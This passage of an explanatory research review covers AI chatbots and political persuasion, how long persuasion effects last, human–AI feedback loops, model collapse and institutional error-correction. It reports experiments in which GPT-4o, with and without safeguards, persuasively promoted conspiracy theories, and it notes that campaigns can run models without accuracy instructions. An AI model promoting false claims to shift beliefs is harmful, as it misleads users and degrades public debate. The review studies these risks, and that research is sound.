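The technology is identical in all three cases. Real effects would vary more, because people who already agree have less room to move. The most persuasive design in the 2025 experiments moved listeners by 15.9 points overall, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. This favours the civic group, but the parties have easier access, since people are more willing to hear from their own side.

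In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
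| Ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary version, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, arguing against a conspiracy theory was on average no more persuasive than arguing for it, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no significant difference. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative. Adding one sentence about accuracy to the chatbot's instructions cut the increase in belief by roughly two-thirds and left the decrease nearly unchanged. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

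These safeguards work only if the model's owner wants them. A campaign that runs its own model can leave out the instruction to be accurate. In the experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the harm and brought belief below its starting level, but a campaign has no reason to arrange one.

Policy opinions are harder to protect than facts, because a chatbot can argue for or against a hospital merger without saying anything false. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could go to whoever can afford the best systems. If every campaign can afford them, influence could go to the AI companies, which decide what their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich one.

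### Whether warmer feelings protect democracy

Treatments that reduce affective polarisation often fail to change support for undemocratic practices, according to Kim and colleagues' summary of work by Voelkel and colleagues. That work includes a megastudy, which compares many treatments in one large sample, and earlier experiments. The results cast doubt on a common reason for wanting to reduce affective polarisation, which is the expectation that citizens who dislike their opponents less will be less willing to cheat or attack them.

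Support for political violence mostly did not change in the chatbot experiments. Kim and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence or undemocratic acts, even from the agreeing opponent that had reduced affective polarisation by 5.3 points. In the experiment after Kirk's death, Costello and colleagues found that support for political violence averaged 12.1 out of 100 among people who discussed the conspiracy theory and 12.0 among those who discussed something else. Slightly less hostile social media feeds did not change support for violence either.

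Zhu and colleagues found one undesirable result. People who defended their own view against the chatbot felt better about their opponents afterwards, but became less supportive of democratic norms than people who defended their view in an essay. Devil's advocates who completed both sessions became slightly more supportive. The researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for their number, so both results need repeating.

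Participants had little room to improve on any of these measures. Answers in Kim and colleagues' survey rarely went above 20 out of 100, and 44% of Zhu and colleagues' participants gave the most democratic answers possible before they started. An average can also obscure changes among the people who matter most. Suppose ten people in a group of 500 score 80 on support for violence and the rest score about 10. A chatbot that halved the scores of those ten would lower the group's average by 0.8 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. Researchers could instead test the chatbots on people who already approve of violence or rule-breaking.

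The null results still make sense if dislike is not the main reason people support undemocratic acts. Dana might accept her party's plan to close polling stations in opposing areas because she thinks the other party would do the same, however she feels about its voters. Hearing that a Republican shares her view of hospitals does not address that belief. A chatbot that accurately told her how many of her opponents reject such tactics might do more, but none of these experiments tested one.

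### How long the effects last

Most of the change disappears, though not at the same rate for every outcome.

| Experiment | What had changed | Time since conversation | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 11% |
| Kim and colleagues (agreeing opponent) | Affective polarisation | At least 4 weeks | 23% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinion on a policy | 1 month | 36–42% |
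| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinion on a policy | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The first two shares are too small to distinguish from zero, although the first is 21% and significant under another statistical method. Opinions on policy seem to last longer than feelings about parties. This may be because people come across new reasons to dislike the other party every day but can go months without hearing more about a particular policy. The comparison is rough because the feelings were measured in Americans and the opinions in Britons. If it holds, a campaign gets more lasting value from one conversation than a group trying to reduce hostility does.

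Repeated conversations might make up for the fading of the effect. No one has tested this properly, and it would work only if people wanted to keep using the chatbot, perhaps every week.

### Who would use one

People find a chatbot opponent easier to face than a human one. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked people to choose between talking politics with an opponent for three minutes and reflecting on their own death. On average, people would accept up to 9.7 minutes of reflection to avoid talking to a person, but only 5.1 to avoid talking to a chatbot. Practising with the chatbot also made them slightly more willing to talk to a human opponent. Afterwards, 67% of those who had practised chose a conversation with a member of the other party over three minutes of reflection, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about cats and dogs.

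Even so, few people would pick such a chatbot over one that takes their side. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants were most satisfied with the agreeing ally. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.3 points lower with the agreeing opponent and 0.8 points lower with the disagreeing ally, and people trusted AI less after talking to either. A company that chose among the four chatbots by measuring satisfaction in an A/B test would therefore release the agreeing ally, which left its users the most polarised.

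Persuasive chatbots can contact people who haven't chosen to use them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Participants in their own research were paid and stayed for a median of 14 minutes, and few people will spend that long on a text conversation with a stranger. But a campaign can send a million messages and needs only a few people to reply, whereas a civic group offering conversations with the other side will mostly attract people who were already willing to listen.

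## AI systems trained on the society they influence

The effect of a conversation with a persuasive chatbot mostly fades within months, but anything the user posted in the meantime stays online. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells Dana that the merged hospital will have no emergency department. She repeats this on Plaza, and three neighbours repeat it too. The next version of the chatbot is then trained on all four posts, which look like four independent sources even though the error came from the chatbot itself.

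This loop runs through a whole society and takes months or years, unlike the loops within one conversation. Like any feedback loop, it can shrink errors as well as enlarge them.

### Two errors that feed each other

Imagine scoring the average error in what people believe and the average error in what AI systems tell them on the same scale. In this invented example, the errors change every year as follows:

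- Next year's social error = 0.8 × this year's social error + 0.3 × this year's AI error
- Next year's AI error = 0.5 × this year's social error + 0.4 × this year's AI error

People correct or forget a fifth of their errors each year but pick up new ones from AI. Developers remove more than half of the AI's old errors when they retrain it, but the public text they train it on adds new ones. The table shows what happens when both errors start at 10 and the AI's influence on society is either 0.3 or 0.2.

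| Year | Social error (0.3) | AI error (0.3) | Social error (0.2) | AI error (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 15.3 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 21.7 | 17.1 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

In the long run, both errors grow by about 3.6% a year at 0.3 and shrink by about 2.6% a year at 0.2. But the AI's error falls from 10 to 9 in the first year in both cases, so someone auditing the AI after one year could not tell the two societies apart.

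After a few years, both errors change by the same factor λ each year. Substituting this into the two rules gives

(λ − 0.8) × (λ − 0.4) = 0.3 × 0.5

and the larger solution is λ = 1.036. The errors grow if λ is above 1, which happens when the product of the two cross-influences (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15) exceeds the product of the shares that each side sheds by itself (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). Lowering 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the first product to 0.10, so the errors die out. The tipping point is 0.24. Neither error would grow without the other, so a study of only the public or only the AI would miss the danger.

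### From a whole network to two quantities

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, show that a network of any size can behave like this pair of rules. They make these assumptions:

- Every question has a true answer, and distortion measures how far a person's beliefs are from it.
- People divide their attention among other people, and no group is completely sealed off.
- Sharing multiplies errors by α, for instance because platforms promote them.
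- People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another.
- Checking and forgetting remove a share δ of the errors in each round.
- Filtering removes a share κ of the AI's error before it reaches anyone.
- When developers retrain the AI, its new error is γ times its old error plus 1 − γ times society's average error.

The two rules then become:

- Next social distortion = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α × social distortion + (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ) × AI distortion
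- Next AI distortion = (1 − γ) × social distortion + γ × AI distortion

Two averages are enough because people keep absorbing one another's errors, so differences between individuals fade, and the AI learns only from the average.

Errors die out if the two weights in the first rule add up to less than 1 and grow if they add up to more. Because the AI's own two weights add up to 1, this condition doesn't depend on γ. A developer that retrains mostly on old data therefore slows the growth or decline of errors, but can't change whether they grow or decline.

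The AI's weights in the invented example add up to 0.9, as if a tenth of its training data contained no errors. Without that error-free data, the society with an AI influence of 0.2 would be exactly at the tipping point, and its errors would never disappear.

### Whether more AI means more error

Bos and Bosi conclude that heavier use of AI calls for stronger filtering, but their formulas support this less than it seems. If a society's errors would die out without AI, α(1 − δ) is below 1. The outcome depends on a sum that averages this number, for information from people, with (1 − δ)(1 − κ), for information from AI. Both numbers are below 1, so the sum is too, however much AI people use and even if nobody filters it. The required filter given by the formula does rise with AI use in such a society, but it stays negative, which means that no filter is needed.

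AI can still push the modelled society past its tipping point if it makes people check information less. Bos and Bosi include this effect later in the paper by letting people choose how much effort to put into checking. People check less when AI content is more common or less accurate, because checking it becomes harder or less rewarding.

| Share of errors removed in each round | Weight on social distortion | Weight on AI distortion | Sum | Result |
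|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.672 | 0.240 | 0.912 | Errors die out |
| 10% | 0.756 | 0.270 | 1.026 | Errors grow |

Filtering out about a tenth of the AI's error would be enough to stop the growth in the second row.

AI's effect also depends on whether it replaces other sources or adds to them. Bos and Bosi assume that people have a fixed amount of attention, so time spent with a chatbot leaves less time for rumours from neighbours. In the invented example, the AI's influence was added to society's own errors, which is why it could overwhelm a public that would otherwise have corrected itself.

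Bos and Bosi derive their rules only for beliefs close to the truth, so the model can show that small errors begin to grow, but not that they end in what the paper calls "informational collapse". The paper contains no data, so the real values of α, δ and the other parameters are unknown.

The model also offers little insight into polarisation. Suppose two equal groups each give 90% of their attention to their own side, and the weight on social distortion is 0.8. If one group's error is initially 10 points larger than the other's, the gap shrinks to 2.6 points after three rounds. If they gave their own side only 60% of their attention, it would shrink to 0.04. Segregation makes local errors last longer, as Bos and Bosi point out, but the groups still converge on a shared error because everyone hears the same AI. As with Burn-Murdoch's simulated users, the loop could divide the groups only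 if AI systems gave them different answers.

### People who learn from a biased machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment that traced an error from people to an AI and back. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on their 5,000 answers chose it 65% of the time.

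A new group then did the task with this system. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. Before working with the AI, they answered "more sad" 50% of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers were "more sad" 56% of the time on average, and 61% by the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias themselves.

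The system exaggerated the bias because its training answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot gave it correct answers with 3% of them switched to "sad", it reproduced a bias of 3 percentage points. When they gave it random answers, 53% of them "sad", it called every set sad, which was its best strategy because there was no other pattern to learn. The participants' answers were 63% accurate and produced a bias of 15 points in the AI, between these extremes. An AI that has to pick one answer could similarly turn a slight majority among contradictory political posts into a uniform reply. A language model wouldn't necessarily do this, because it can give different answers on different occasions.

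People did not exaggerate the bias as the AI had. When participants, rather than an AI, learned from the first group's answers, they chose "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. The next group worked with these participants' answers and did not become more biased. Participants also picked up less of the AI's bias when they believed it was a person.

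In the same research, participants working without an AI became less biased with practice, and the share of "more sad" answers fell from 57% in the first block to 52% in the later ones. An accurate AI also improved people's judgements.

Glickman and Sharot did not train a second AI on the people influenced by the first, so their experiment did not test a complete feedback loop. The bias could not have kept growing at the same rate for long. The AI's bias was five times that of the people it learned from, and five times the participants' 11-point bias in the final block would be about 57 points, which exceeds the maximum possible bias of 50.

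Judging faces for half a second is also very different from forming a political opinion. The working draft *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, March 2026) cites research closer to politics. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their stated views towards its position. Padmakumar and He found that texts by different people became more alike when the writers used the same model. Both findings concern AI's influence on what people write or think, but neither shows those texts changing a later model.

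### Models trained on earlier models' text

Researchers have also studied how public text affects the new models trained on it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model from Meta, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on it, and repeated the process. Later models predicted the original text less well and sometimes produced sentences that the first model would never have produced. When asked to continue a passage about medieval church builders, the first model wrote about church architecture, while the fifth generation after it wrote about translation into more than 100 languages.

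Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. It begins with the loss of rare material. Suppose one post in a thousand expresses a particular view, and a model learns from 1,000 posts chosen at random. The chance that none of them expresses it is 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If none does, and the next model learns only from this one's output, the view is lost permanently. Shumailov and colleagues prove that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to a fixed number of its own samples eventually shrinks to a single point.

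In politics, this would make AI systems more uniform, which is nearly the opposite of polarisation. It could still make the public worse informed, because a rare post that is lost might be from a nurse who has read the plans and knows that the emergency department will stay open.

Performance deteriorated only slightly when each new generation also trained on a random tenth of the original human text. A simple calculation with invented numbers suggests why. If each generation adds 1 unit of error and inherits all the error of the one before, the error after 30 generations is 30. If a tenth of the training data is always fresh and accurate, each generation inherits only nine-tenths of the old error, so the total is 9.6 after 30 generations and can never exceed 10. With a fifth of the data fresh, the limit is 5.

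Decline may not be inevitable, even when models are trained only on generated data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset. The prediction comes from a simplified kind of network, and the paper leaves to future work its extension to nonlinear models, which include today's chatbots. Stability also does not guarantee accuracy, because a series of models could settle on a mistake.

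Training on text written by people does more to preserve variety than to keep out false beliefs. Dana wrote her post about the emergency department herself, so a developer would count it as new human text, and even a perfect detector of AI writing would let it through. The supply of independent text may also be shrinking. Bos and Bosi cite research that found AI had reduced participation in online communities where people answer one another's questions in public.

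### How institutions could stop noticing errors

The share of its errors that a society corrects each year depends partly on its newspapers, courts, regulators and election offices. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat such institutions as a loop with three stages. Citizens send votes, complaints and comments (input). Officials weigh them and decide (processing). The institution publishes its decisions and reasons so that people can challenge them (feedback). Errors can survive if any stage stops influencing the next, and the draft lists seven ways AI could cause this. The hospital merger shows how the seven might combine.

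Someone has to notice the false claim about the emergency department before it can be corrected. If a newspaper printed it, a competitor could point out the mistake. A chatbot may tell thousands of people in private, leaving no shared record to dispute. If most people use similar models, their ideas about what the problem is may also become more alike, a risk the draft calls belief homogenisation. At the same time, a chatbot with a long memory of each user may make that user's opinions harder to revise, which is called belief reinforcement.

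Officials then have to check the claim. Suppose the health authority can read 200 public comments a week and usually receives 150. If AI makes comments so easy to write that 300 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 100 a week and reaches 1,200 after twelve weeks. Every comment may be honest and polite, so making the chatbot safer would not help. Officials also lose a rough guide to public feeling, because a long, well-argued letter no longer shows that its author spent an evening on it. The draft describes a similar problem in the media, where producing a plausible claim takes far less work than checking it.

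If the authority used AI to sort the comments, citizens might be unable to find out why it had ignored theirs. A model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, a system can make millions of decisions, which is too many to review, and trade secrets can keep auditors out.

The last two risks affect whether a government responds at all. It may buy models whose developers have already decided which arguments count as reasonable. And if AI does more of the work that states once needed citizens to do, leaders have less reason to listen to the public.

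Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven problems are already visible to some degree, but their examples show strain more clearly than failure. In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. The calls cost little to make, and finding their source took an investigation across several states. In March 2022, a fake video of Ukraine's president calling for surrender diverted officials at a dangerous moment, but people quickly exposed it. Activists who flooded American election offices with records requests after 2020 did so without advanced AI.

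The speed at which AI systems change may cause strained institutions to fail. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out that companies can update a model within days, whereas laws, skills and social norms take months or years to change. If a regulator investigates an error in one model, and three new models have learned the same error by the time the inquiry ends, correcting the first model will not be enough.

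### What weakens the loop

Each force that could dampen the loop lowers one of the four weights in the invented example. The table shows how far each weight would have to fall to stop growth if the others stayed the same.

| What changes | Weight it lowers | Present value | Value at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and institutions correct more of society's errors | Society's influence on its own next error | 0.80 | 0.75 |
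| Companies filter AI answers, or people rely on them less | AI's influence on society | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Developers clean the public text they train on | Society's influence on AI | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Developers remove more of the model's old errors | AI's influence on its own next error | 0.40 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, the smallest change is in the top row, where people need to correct a quarter of their errors each year instead of a fifth. Conversely, in a society that corrected slightly more than a quarter, errors could start to grow if institutions became a little worse at their job, which is the kind of damage that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear. With other numbers, the smallest change would be to a different force, but small improvements to all four can add up. Changing the weights to 0.78, 0.28, 0.46 and 0.38 would stop the growth, although none of these changes would be enough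 alone.

Data filtering is the force that developers control most directly. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Ensign and colleagues in which a program sent police to the district with the most predicted crime. Officers found crimes where they were sent, and the program learned from their reports and sent them back to the same places until its predictions no longer matched the historical records. Ensign and colleagues corrected this loop by making the program less likely to send police to a district as crimes discovered there entered its data. A chatbot developer could similarly give less weight to claims that spread only after its own model began making them. This would catch Dana's post, which a detector of AI writing would miss, but the developer would need records of what its model had told people and when.

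Outside evidence can correct false claims without anyone's approval. When the merged hospital opens, people can see whether it has an emergency department, and false claims about this will probably fade. No similar event will test the claim that the merger's supporters want pensioners to die. The feedback loop between people and AI systems may therefore correct checkable errors but leave intact the beliefs about opponents' motives that matter most for affective polarisation.

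Rival sources help if they make different mistakes. Ten chatbots trained on the same four posts would all repeat the claim, and a user who compared them would become more confident in it. A reporter who called the hospital would add new information. AI can also correct people's mistakes, as chatbots did in the British trials by Luettgau and colleagues.

Taiwan provides at least one encouraging case of public correction. When adverts with faked images of famous people spread on social media there in 2024, the government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens recommended making platforms liable for such adverts and requiring labels on unsigned ones. Parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation adverts fell by 94% within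 a year. Without a comparison country, nobody can tell how much of the fall the law caused. Fake adverts are also easier to target than sincere mistakes, because the person in the picture can confirm that the advert is false.

Some people expect societies to adapt to AI without special effort, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that societies may have years to adjust this time instead of decades, and that AI could weaken the institutions that would have to manage the adjustment. Neither side can yet support its forecast with measurements of the whole feedback loop between people and AI systems.

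Researchers could reasonably start in the laboratory by repeating the experiment with the faces, training a second AI on the answers of the people who had worked with the first, giving it to new participants and continuing for several rounds. They could tell some groups the correct answer on one trial in ten, tell others on one trial in three and never tell the rest. The results would show how much outside evidence it takes for the loop to correct errors instead of amplifying them, at least in judgements of sad and happy faces.
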